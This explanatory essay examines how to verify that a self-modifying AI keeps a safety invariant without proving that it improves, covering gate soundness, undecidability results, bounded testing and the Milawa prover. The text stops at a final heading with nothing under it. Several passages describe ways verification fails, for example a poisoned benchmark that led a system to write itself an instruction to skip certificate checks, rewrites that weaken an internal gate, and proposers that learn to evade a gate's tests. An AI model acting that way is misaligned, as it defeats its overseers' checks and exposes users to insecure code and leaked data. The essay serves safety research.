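# Verifying that a self-modifying AI stays safe without verifying that it reasons better

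## What does it mean to verify safety without verifying improvement?

A self-modifying AI system can change its own code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its reasoning procedure. In the extreme case, it replaces itself with a different system. Whatever exists after the change is called its successor. For decades such systems existed mainly in theory, but engineers now build them routinely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formalises one design, in which the language model stays frozen while the agent rewrites the prompts and tools around it and the code that coordinates them. Verifying such a change means checking it before it takes effect, ideally with a proof, but this definition doesn't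 specify what the proof should establish.

Suppose a self-modifying agent reads client files, drafts letters and sends mail for a law firm. Its planner, the component that turns a request into a sequence of actions, chooses one step at a time. The agent writes a new planner that searches over whole sequences of steps before acting, and proposes to install it. A procedure called the gate must accept or reject the proposal. The gate could be a proof checker, a test suite or a second AI model.

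The gate could check whether the agent will do its work better with the new planner. It could also check whether the agent will still keep client files confidential. A planner can pass either check and fail the other. A stronger planner may find a way to finish a task that uses a gap in the confidentiality rule, one the old planner never searched far enough to reach. A worse planner may be slow and clumsy but still keep the files confidential.

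Recent surveys distinguish checking that an update is safe from checking that it is an improvement. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, treat "Improvement Validity" and "Constraint Preservation" as matters that need separate evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) assigns every candidate update a usefulness score and the safety evidence that must exist before anyone commits to it. The survey suggests that drift may occur when selection omits the relevant constraints and retains updates whose safety assumptions no longer hold. It does not claim that usefulness and safety are opposed in general.

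### Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

The purest design for the first check is much older than today's agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, provided that it first proves the rewrite useful. The initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program text, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$. A typical $u$ is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

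$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ the end of the machine's life. The expectation runs over $\mu$, a probability distribution for how the environment reacts. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof, until some proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

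$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

Control then passes to the rewrite, which may overwrite everything, the proof searcher included.

"Do not switch" means "keep searching", so the right-hand side already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might find later. This is why Schmidhuber can call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, given $u$ and the consistency of the axioms. The proof must also account for all later self-changes that the current one makes possible.

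For the law firm's agent, then, the theorem would concern the total reward over its remaining life with the new planner, accounting for the time it takes to install. This is a lot to prove, and Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because time and memory run out. He also gives a relaxed version with $\geq$ in place of $>$, under which the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change makes things no worse. The proof must still compare two expected utilities, so this version is not the weaker demand that a safety gate needs.

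A Gödel machine never proves that it *reasons* better. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments a machine earns the most reward by becoming "dumb". If the task is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Safety counts only if somebody writes it into the utility function $u$, and the machine can then trade it against other rewards. Suppose a leaked client file lowers $u$ by 1,000 units. A new planner that raises the chance of a leak by one percentage point, but adds 20 units of expected reward from other work, has a net expected gain of 10 units, so it passes.

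### Why "better reasoning" resists definition

One could drop $u$ and have the gate measure the quality of reasoning directly. The best-known candidate for such a measure comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It scores a policy $\pi$ by its expected reward in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

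$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. That length depends on the machine that runs the program, so the score does too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, with a suitable choice of reference machine, any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to be optimal by this measure, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. A gate based on the score could therefore pass or fail the same planner depending on the reference machine, and the theory doesn't determine which machine to use.

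*Logical Induction* (2016) addresses the narrower problem of reasoning about logical facts with limited computing power. Its criterion is roughly that no efficient betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's beliefs. *Logical Induction* describes this as a criterion that "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning". The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they don't help in deciding whether a new planner is better than the last one.

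In practice, measured reasoning performance in language models often means the share of correct answers, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions in use and concludes that what people mean by reasoning "is not clear at all". Agents that now rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use empirical tests instead of Schmidhuber's proofs, and *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that their benchmark gains do not by themselves establish safety or generality. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement so that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. A good definition of better reasoning may still be found, but until then a gate that requires it has no specification, that is, no precise statement of the property it must check.

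### The induction over versions

Verifying safety alone is the weaker demand, and it requires someone to fix a property S in advance. S is a safety invariant if the first system satisfies it and every successor must also satisfy it. The gate then checks whether each successor satisfies S, but not whether it reasons better.

A gate is sound if it never accepts a modification that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define both terms for improvement. Their gate is a procedure $V(p,q)$ that always halts and returns 1 if system $q$ may replace system $p$. With $J$ as the true score, soundness means that $V(p,q)=1$ implies $J(q) > J(p)$, and completeness is the converse. They also prove that no such gate can be both sound and complete in full generality, though how this limit bears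 on safety needs separate treatment. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) instead defines soundness for safety. A sound gate in this sense accepts only safe modifications, and the definition does not compare the new system with its predecessor.

Suppose now that $A_0$ is the first system and $A_n$ is the version in force after $n$ proposals.

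1. $A_0$ has S.
2. If $A_n$ has S, so does $A_{n+1}$. When the gate rejects the proposal, $A_{n+1}$ is just $A_n$. When a sound gate accepts it, the successor has S.

So every version has S, no matter how many there are or how capable they become. The argument would hold even if every upgrade made the system worse at its job. It also holds if the gate is incomplete and rejects some safe upgrades. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless, so Scrivens also requires that the expected number of beneficial modifications the gate accepts grow without bound.

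Unsoundness is much harder to tolerate. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of lacking S, the chance that a hundred consecutive changes all have S is about 37%. Scrivens therefore requires the gate's false acceptance rates to have a finite sum over an infinite series of proposals, so they must shrink as the series goes on.

The base case needs its own evidence, because the gate examines only proposals and $A_0$ was never a proposal. A gate that checks S afresh in each successor will at least stop a flaw in $A_0$ from passing through the first accepted change, although $A_0$ itself runs until then. A less demanding gate checks only that the successor has S if the predecessor did, so it will let a flaw in $A_0$ pass from version to version indefinitely. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which an inherited flaw persisted. Poisoned benchmark tasks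 led a self-improving system to write itself a standing instruction to bypass the verification of security certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

Step 2 also assumes that the same sound gate checks every new version. If the gate is part of the system, a rewrite can weaken it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for a class of programs that contain their own description, some series of viable rewrites leads from such a program to any source code, and no part of its working body is structurally immune. An evaluator inside the program affects which rewrites it goes through but doesn't make any source code unreachable. So either S has to include the clause "runs a sound gate", or the gate has to be somewhere the system cannot write to.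 *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) shows the induction in engineering practice. Each new capability must pass an acceptance suite that the developers declare beforehand, and the developers recheck the original safety invariants, unmodified, as capabilities accumulate across six releases. Whether a loop can do this without human input remains open, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

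### Safety, liveness and comparison

The technical sense of "safety" in computer science explains why the induction suits some properties and not others. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

A safety property forbids some bad thing, such as two processes using the same resource at once. Formally, if a run violates the property, then some finite opening stretch of it already rules out satisfying the property, however the run continues. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually, such as the program terminating. Any finite opening stretch can be continued so that the run satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property defined as a set of runs is the intersection of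 a safety property and a liveness property.

The distinction matters in practice because safety and liveness require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that the starting state is acceptable and that each step keeps it acceptable, which is the induction over versions on a smaller scale. One can also treat the whole lineage of systems as a single long run in which each rewrite is another step. To prove a liveness property, one shows that some measure of the distance left to the goal keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

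Most safety properties are also easier to guarantee than good performance, partly because a system can satisfy them by doing nothing. The newsletter Computer Things slightly overstates this when it says that a system satisfies all safety properties "if it just sits there and does nothing". For example, "answers every alarm within five seconds" is a safety property, since a missed deadline shows up in a finite run, but an idle system violates it.

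Safety and liveness are properties of single runs, whereas improvement compares two systems, usually by their averages, so it is neither. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, show that properties of single runs cannot express even an average within one system. Whether a system keeps its mean response time under one second depends on all its runs together, and a slow run is harmless if the rest are fast. They call a property of the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. One can compare two systems by stating a hyperproperty of their product system, whose states are pairs of states from each. Improvement can therefore be expressed as a hyperproperty once somebody supplies the score, but Clarkson and Schneider report that they have no complete verification methods for hyperproperties.

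Some of what people ordinarily call safety also belongs to that upper level. If every sequence of actions open to the new planner was already open to the old one, any property that held for every single run of the old planner also holds for every run of the new one, but secrecy may still fail. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, where nothing determines which of the three it chooses. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is narrowed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it does nothing it could not do before, yet it now reveals the secret.

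### Where an invariant can attach

What a proof of S involves depends on what S is about. The law firm's worry about confidentiality can take at least three forms.

A structural invariant concerns the code, for example that the module that filters outgoing traffic is unchanged, byte for byte, and that every network call passes through it. A gate can check this by reading the successor's program. A behavioural invariant concerns inputs and outputs, for example that the agent never writes to the network after reading a file, which Clarkson and Schneider formalise as a property of single runs. A proof of this has to cover everything the successor might do. An outcome invariant concerns effects in the world, for example that no client's secrets reach an outsider. Proving it takes assumptions about printers, couriers and other people, which Schmidhuber's environment axioms would have to supply.

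The firm cares about the outcome, and the other two are stand-ins for it. The filter can stay unchanged while a cleverer planner hides client data in file names that the filter lets through. The agent can follow the network rule exactly and still send a page by post. It can also break the network rule without doing any harm, for example by requesting a train timetable just after opening a file.

Goal preservation, the invariant that a successor pursues the same goal as its predecessor, has attracted the most theoretical attention. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, treats it as a property of the goal system in which top-level goals stay fixed while everything else changes. An earlier design in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) aims at "steadfastness", which also requires intelligence to improve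 radically, and so again involves comparing the successor's intelligence with its predecessor's. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that for an agent's ability to modify itself to be harmless, the agent must anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judge the future by its current utility function, not the one it would have afterwards.

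Where the goal is an explicit formula, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, goal preservation can be structural, meaning that the successor contains the same formula. The Gödel machine doesn't require this, since it may change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. The law firm's agent has no such formula. Its goal lies partly in a prompt and partly in trained weights, so a gate would have to check what the successor chooses across many situations. Goal preservation is never an outcome invariant, because a system can pursue a goal and fail to achieve it.

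Whichever form S takes, the induction depends on whether anyone, including the system itself, can prove S of a successor that may be more capable than the prover. It also depends on whether S can still be stated if the successor models the world with different concepts. For example, a planner that blends everything it has read into one compressed memory may have nothing that corresponds to "reading a client file". If so, part of a rule about what must not happen after reading a client file would no longer refer to anything in the planner.

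## Why might safety be provable when improvement is not?

If the law firm's gate cannot verify that the new planner is safe, it can reject the planner. The firm then keeps the old agent, which already satisfies the safety invariant S, so the gate has still served its purpose. A gate meant to secure improvement can also reject a planner it cannot verify, but then the firm gets no improvement. This difference is the best reason to think that safety is easier to guarantee than improvement.

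A proof of safety also doesn't have to cover everything the new planner does, because it can rest on a sufficient condition that is visible in the code. Suppose every outgoing message passes through a fixed filter that blocks any text containing a client's name. Then no outgoing message will contain a client's name, whichever planner the agent uses. Proofs of improvement rarely have such a shortcut. Whether the agent does better work depends on which letters it writes, so a proof would have to analyze the planner itself.

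That leaves usefulness, which the firm can test instead of proving. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, built a system that divides the work this way. A language model writes agent programs that call other models, and each call carries a formal contract for its output. A wrapper checks the output, samples again if the check fails, and can fall back on a default that a verifier has already approved. The system then looks for the program $f$ that solves

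$$\max_f \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_i \in D} R(x_i, f(x_i)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x:\ \text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, f(x))$$

The reward $R$ is an average over a finite training set $D$, so usefulness is measured. The constraint covers every input that satisfies the precondition, and the verifier proves it for every possible setting of the models' weights, so later fine-tuning cannot break it. The resulting agents never violated a constraint on four kinds of task, and they also outperformed the alternatives. On a program annotation benchmark, for example, 97.0% of their answers passed verification, compared with 86.9% for the best baseline. Banerjee and colleagues think the constraints helped here by pruning bad candidates early.

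The proof assumes that the contract and checkers supplied by users are correct, so the guarantee is only as good as they are. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, lists other ways a proof can fail in practice: the formal model may not fit reality, the people running the verification may make mistakes, and the proof software may have bugs. He concludes that proofs greatly increase reliability but don't remove the need for testing and run-time checks.

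### The candidate that does the opposite

The stronger claim that an algorithm can decide safety but not improvement is false.

Moser and colleagues prove their limit on improvement gates with a simple score. A program $p$ has $J(p)=1$ if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and $J(p)=0$ otherwise. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, and suppose that some gate $V$ always halts and is both sound and complete. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code. So there is a program $q$ that, on input 0, runs the gate on $p$ and itself, then outputs the opposite of the verdict, $1 - V(p,q)$.

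If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete.

Moser and colleagues also show that neither randomizing the gate nor hiding its code avoids the problem. If a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, one could simulate all its possible coin flips and take the more probable verdict, which would give a deterministic gate of the kind the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from writing $q$, but $q$ still exists, and a proposer who sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate.

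Now suppose the score is replaced with a prohibition on mailing client files to outsiders. Let $G$ be a safety gate that always halts, and let $r$ be a program that runs $G$ on its own code, mails a client file to an outsider if $G$ accepts, and does nothing if $G$ rejects. If $G$ accepts $r$, it has accepted an unsafe program, and if it rejects $r$, it has rejected a safe one. So no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete for this prohibition either.

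*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds a similar program for gates that accept only on a checkable certificate. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the certifier is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action. The program is therefore safe, but the certifier can never confirm it. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple certifiers. None of the certifiers approved its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps. Every sound certifier misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to its list by hand would create a sound certifier that missed none, which the argument above rules out.

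In one respect, safety is harder to verify than improvement. If the designers know that $J(p)=0$, they can confirm a real improvement by running the candidate until it outputs 1. But running a program for a finite time cannot confirm that it will never mail a file. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that, for a prohibition, some procedure eventually confirms every violation, but no procedure confirms every case of compliance.

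A sound gate must reject $r$. Once rejected, $r$ is a safe program, so the law firm has lost one safe upgrade. The firm keeps its old agent, which is also safe, and no files leak. The loss would look more serious if $r$ ran an excellent new planner whenever the gate rejected it, but the proposer could then submit that planner by itself, without the self-reference, and the gate might well accept it.

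A sound improvement gate must also reject $q$, and it then loses an improvement, which is what the gate was meant to admit. The case for requiring only safety therefore rests on what is lost when a gate must reject a program and on the availability of sufficient conditions, not on decidability.

### Rice's theorem and the right to choose

Both impossibility results are closely related to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if a property concerns what a program computes rather than how its code looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof is short for a prohibition such as "never mail a client file." For any program $M$ and input $w$, one can write a new program that first simulates $M$ on $w$, with no outside effects, and then mails a client file. The new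 program is unsafe exactly if $M$ halts on $w$. A gate that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible.

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this argument that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers can make a program easier to verify by writing it in a transparent style. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this by assuming that a superintelligence might run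 arbitrary programs as subroutines, but CSER answered that designers could build it not to do so.

A LessWrong post, *design implement and verify*, describes a function that adds two numbers correctly if and only if a particular Turing machine runs forever. Deciding whether the function works may be hopeless, but someone building a calculator doesn't have to, because they can write a different program that adds. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is pessimistic about general certification, accepts that the undecidability results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

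This reply needs an adjustment before it applies to self-modification, because here the system writes the proposals and its designers do not. The designers can still choose what the gate will consider. Pérez-Acle states the requirement as

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

where $P$ is the set of all safe programs, $O$ the set of programs the gate is obliged to admit, and $A$ the set it does admit. The gate needn't recognise all of $P$. It needs some checkable set $A$ that includes everything in $O$ and nothing unsafe. Engineers already use such gates. The verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof and the gate merely checks it, which puts the hard work on the proposer.

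A crude choice of $A$ can reject many safe models. Pérez-Acle enumerated every finite model with three, four or five states and applied the simplest possible rule, that the forbidden action must appear nowhere in the model. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew. A better analysis would admit more of them, since models this small can be classified exactly.

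In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a class of changes for which some improvement can be proved as well as safety. He treats the agent's program as the invariant and excludes actions that explicitly modify it. But the agent may find that it could do better by removing inefficiencies from the program, which would give it a motive to break the invariant. So Hibbard wants the program to allow such improvements and include functions that verify their correctness. For example, the law firm's agent could replace a slow search through its calendar with a fast one if both always return the same result. The new search is measurably faster, so recognizing the improvement doesn't require a theory of good reasoning.

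Hibbard notes that a finite agent in a finite environment could always settle these questions with unlimited computing power. Real agents may fail to find a proof, so he would let them test the replacement on sample inputs, up to a chosen probability of error, which makes the guarantee statistical. He also concedes that he has no proof that the whole design keeps its intention over time, partly because an agent might build other agents that modify it from outside.

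### Must a certified system stop being general?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting the class of programs gives away too much. The paper models self-modification as a computable function $\Phi$ that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. Its central theorem concerns the set of programs whose safety status stays the same under one such step:

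$$\{x : x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}\}$$

Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide which programs keep their safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property rather than to safety itself. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

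One assumption is that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe. This doesn't fit ordinary prohibitions, since a silent agent leaks nothing. The mismatch is easy to fix, because the proof only needs one program whose status $\Phi$ preserves and another whose status it changes.

The theorem's key assumption is that $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The induction over versions rules this out for any system behind a sound gate, so the theorem applies only to self-modification without one. It doesn't show that a sound gate is impossible, and the eBPF verifier and proof-carrying code are reasons to think one is possible.

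The step from the theorem to the dichotomy also has a gap. The dichotomy is about someone who already knows that the current version is safe and wants to know whether the next one will be. The theorem doesn't assume that knowledge, and the whole difficulty may lie in getting it. In the paper's own example, "safe" means that a program gives an output for every input, and $\Phi$ replaces each program with one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can tell immediately that the next one won't be. The set in the theorem is still undecidable, but only because it's undecidable which programs were safe to begin with.

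Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem "simply does not apply" if designers limit $\Phi$ to a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, though this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general". In the paper, a system is general only if it can modify itself without restriction, so any restricted system is narrow by definition. But the agents that Banerjee and colleagues built are certified without being static, since their contracts hold even as training changes their weights and so what they compute. Whether an agent of this kind could become general in the ordinary sense, competent at most of what people do, is an open empirical question. CSER argues that even surpassing humans at all routine tasks wouldn't require running arbitrary subroutines. If that's right, the real conflict is between certification and *unrestricted*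 self-modification, which is much less alarming than the conflict in the paper's title.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo et al., 2024) recommends architectures that always halt, which avoids Turing's halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita replies that one can check a single finite system by exhaustive search, but that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. The gate only needs to check a single system, because it faces one proposed successor at a time. Even then, exhaustive search is rarely feasible. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ states, and Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take on the order of $2^m$ steps for some programs of about $m$ bits. So besides being finite, the successor needs code structured to keep the proofs short. The old version also has to stay in charge until the check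 finishes, because otherwise the successor would act before it is certified.

### What a bounded test would miss

Most gates in use today run the candidate for a limited time and look at the results, without proving anything about its unlimited behaviour. Moser and colleagues show that this restores the missing guarantees in a limited form. Suppose each candidate runs for at most $T$ steps, and there are also limits on the number of proposals and the time spent generating each one. Let $J_T(p)=1$ if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps. A procedure that simulates every proposal within these limits always halts, never returns a candidate that fails to raise $J_T$, and finds one that raises it if there is one among the proposals. The self-referential trick no longer works because a candidate would have to run the procedure inside itself to do the opposite of what the procedure decides. This takes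 more than $T$ steps, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

An update can raise the bounded score $J_T$ while lowering the true score $J$. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update does this. Each version answers some tasks correctly within the time limit, answers others correctly but too late, and gets the rest wrong. With six tasks, the series runs as follows.

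| Version | Correct within the limit (bounded score) | Correct after the limit | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update trades two slow correct answers for one fast correct answer. The gate approves all three updates, and it is sound and complete for the score it measures. No program in the series refers to itself or uses deception.

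*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that replays past cases before it lets an agent keep a new rule. The gate rejected 383 proposals on replay evidence. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour that the gate was protecting, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have kept them. Even with the fuller check, which covered at most two protected cases per round, performance declined as individually approved rules accumulated.

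A bounded test of an invariant also misses failures that occur after the test ends. Suppose version $i$ of the law firm's agent behaves perfectly for $T$ steps and then mails out $i$ client files. Every version passes a $T$-step test, but each upgrade leaks one more file. An improvement gate rewards the trade in the table because its test measures the visible gain but not the hidden loss. A safety gate gives no credit for gains, so it does not itself favour the leaking version over a clean one. Selection would again favour leaking if a separate test of usefulness chose among the candidates and leaking happened to help with the work.

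The firm can remove this blind spot by shutting down every run after $T$ steps and erasing whatever the run might pass on to a later one. There is then no behaviour after the limit for the test to miss. The blockchain Ethereum similarly limits the computation in each transaction. However, Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about the first $T$ steps must take roughly $T$ steps on some programs, so in the worst case it saves little time over running the program in a sandbox.

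Inputs are harder to limit than time. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of systems in which version $t$ behaves well on inputs 0 to $t$ and badly on all others. If the test suite at stage $t$ consists of inputs 0 to $t$, every version passes every test despite being unsafe. The same construction defeats any test that covers finitely many inputs and passes a system that behaves well on all of them, as long as the system can receive other inputs.

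Pérez-Acle ran bounded tests on 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. With a limit of 32 steps it missed 0.2% of the longest ones, and with 128 or more it missed none. Programs that violate safety only after many steps are evidently rare among random programs, but they are easy to write on purpose. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and it passed every test up to a million steps.

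A self-modifying agent is somewhere between these cases. It doesn't propose random programs, and if it learns from the gate's verdicts, its proposals will tend towards whatever the gate fails to detect. *DoppelVet* (2026) studies updates that give a verifier identical evidence but lead to different safety outcomes. Its method constructs an alternative update that the verifier can't distinguish from the original, runs both from the same state, and compares the outcomes. Over ten generations of self-updates, this cut the share of runs with any degradation from 30.39% to 0.43%. But the method still depends on which runs it compares, so it can't replace a proof that covers every input.

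### What the weaker demand gives up

A gate that rejects everything is perfectly safe, so a proof of safety can't guarantee any progress. A gate that accepts upgrades may not bring much progress either. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that satisfy the specification earn very little reward, and they call these programs "safe but ineffective". The whole series in the table above could pass a flawless confidentiality gate and leave the law firm with an agent that never leaks a file but gets half its tasks wrong.

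Requiring proofs of improvement as well would not solve this. Moser and colleagues show that a gate which accepts only proved improvements, as the Gödel machine does, must miss infinitely many real ones. The agent therefore has to rely on tests to improve, and tests can drift. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger budget, which in their example would reveal the slow correct answers that the agent has lost. If the firm finds such a loss, it can reinstall an earlier version, which is as safe as the current one because every version that passed a sound gate has S.

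## Has a reasoning system ever been upgraded on a proof of soundness alone?

Yes, the theorem prover Milawa has. Jared Davis built this program, which constructs and checks formal proofs, for his 2009 PhD at the University of Texas at Austin. Milawa replaces its own proof checker ten times. Each replacement requires a proof that the new checker accepts only formulas the original checker could have proved, but no proof that it is faster or more useful. Davis and Myreen (2015) remark in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be "perfectly safe, though not useful".

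### The kernel and the first upgrade

Milawa starts as a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define the Level 1 proof checker, and most of the rest is a loop that processes the user's commands. The logic covers numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, with 56 axioms and 13 rules of inference. A proof is a tree of steps, and the checker confirms that each step applies one of the rules correctly. The project's page, Kookamara's *Milawa*, describes this checker as short enough for mathematicians to verify by their usual "social process".

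The rules are so small that proofs become enormous. Level 1 cannot even turn "A or B" into "B or A" in a single step. It has to introduce the formula $\neg A \lor A$ and then apply a rule called cut:

$$\frac{A \lor B \qquad \neg A \lor A}{B \lor A}$$

A more capable checker would accept the swap as one step. Installing such a checker takes four stages.

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. The kernel compiles the same definition into a Lisp program, so a proof about the function is also about the program that will run.
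2. The user proves a formula called the fidelity claim. If $C_1$ is the Level 1 checker and $C$ the new one, the claim is roughly
$$\forall x:\; C(x) \Rightarrow \exists p:\; C_1(p) \,\wedge\, \text{conclusion}(p) = \text{conclusion}(x)$$
Whenever the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof of some formula, a full Level 1 proof $p$ of the same formula exists.
3. The user issues the command `switch` with the new checker's name. The kernel makes the change if the fidelity claim is among the theorems it has already accepted, and otherwise stops with an error.
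4. The new checker now handles all proofs, including the proof of the next checker's fidelity claim.

To prove the fidelity claim, Davis wrote, for each new kind of step, a function that expands it into Level 1 steps. He then proved that the expansion always passes the Level 1 checker and ends in the right formula. Milawa therefore never has to carry out the expansion. Moore explains in *Milawa* that knowing the long proof exists is enough.

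Level 2 adds 26 rules, including the swap. Its fidelity claim had to be proved in Level 1 steps, and Davis and Myreen report serious doubts early in the project that this could be done. The finished proof includes 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB.

### What the higher levels can do

Davis and Myreen measured the effect of the upgrades by constructing a proof of one moderately difficult theorem at each level. Proof sizes are in millions of ordered pairs, the units from which Milawa builds its data.

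| Level | What it adds | Proof size | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original rules | Too large to construct | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Tracking of assumed equalities | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core of case splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
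| 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

Level 11 can apply a whole sequence of proof methods as one step. Its proof of this theorem is about 300 times smaller than the Level 2 proof, and an attempt to prove it at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory.

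Levels 5 and 10 were slightly slower than their predecessors at checking this theorem, so a gate that required every upgrade to reduce checking time on it would have rejected both. To make the upgrades useful, Davis chose new rules by measuring which proof methods took up the most space. Those measurements influenced only what he proposed; the kernel did not use them, much as the verifier in Banerjee and colleagues' system does not use the reward.

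Even after the upgrades, Level 11 can prove only the formulas that Level 1 could prove with unlimited time and memory. Each new checker still accepts all the old steps, so the set of provable formulas is the same at every level. The upgrades only reduce the time and memory Milawa needs to prove them. Some of that gain may come from Milawa's format, which has to store every proof in full. Davis and Myreen note that provers in the LCF tradition can discard intermediate steps as they go.

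Milawa also helped produce the evidence for its own upgrades. According to Moore, Davis used the unverified high-level prover to find proofs of its own correctness, translated them into steps the trusted checker could read, and had the checker examine them. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which describes a later project of this kind, calls a theorem prover that proves itself correct "a type of circular proof". The circularity is harmless in Milawa because the trusted checker would have rejected a faulty prover's proof of its own correctness.

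### From "provable" to "accepted"

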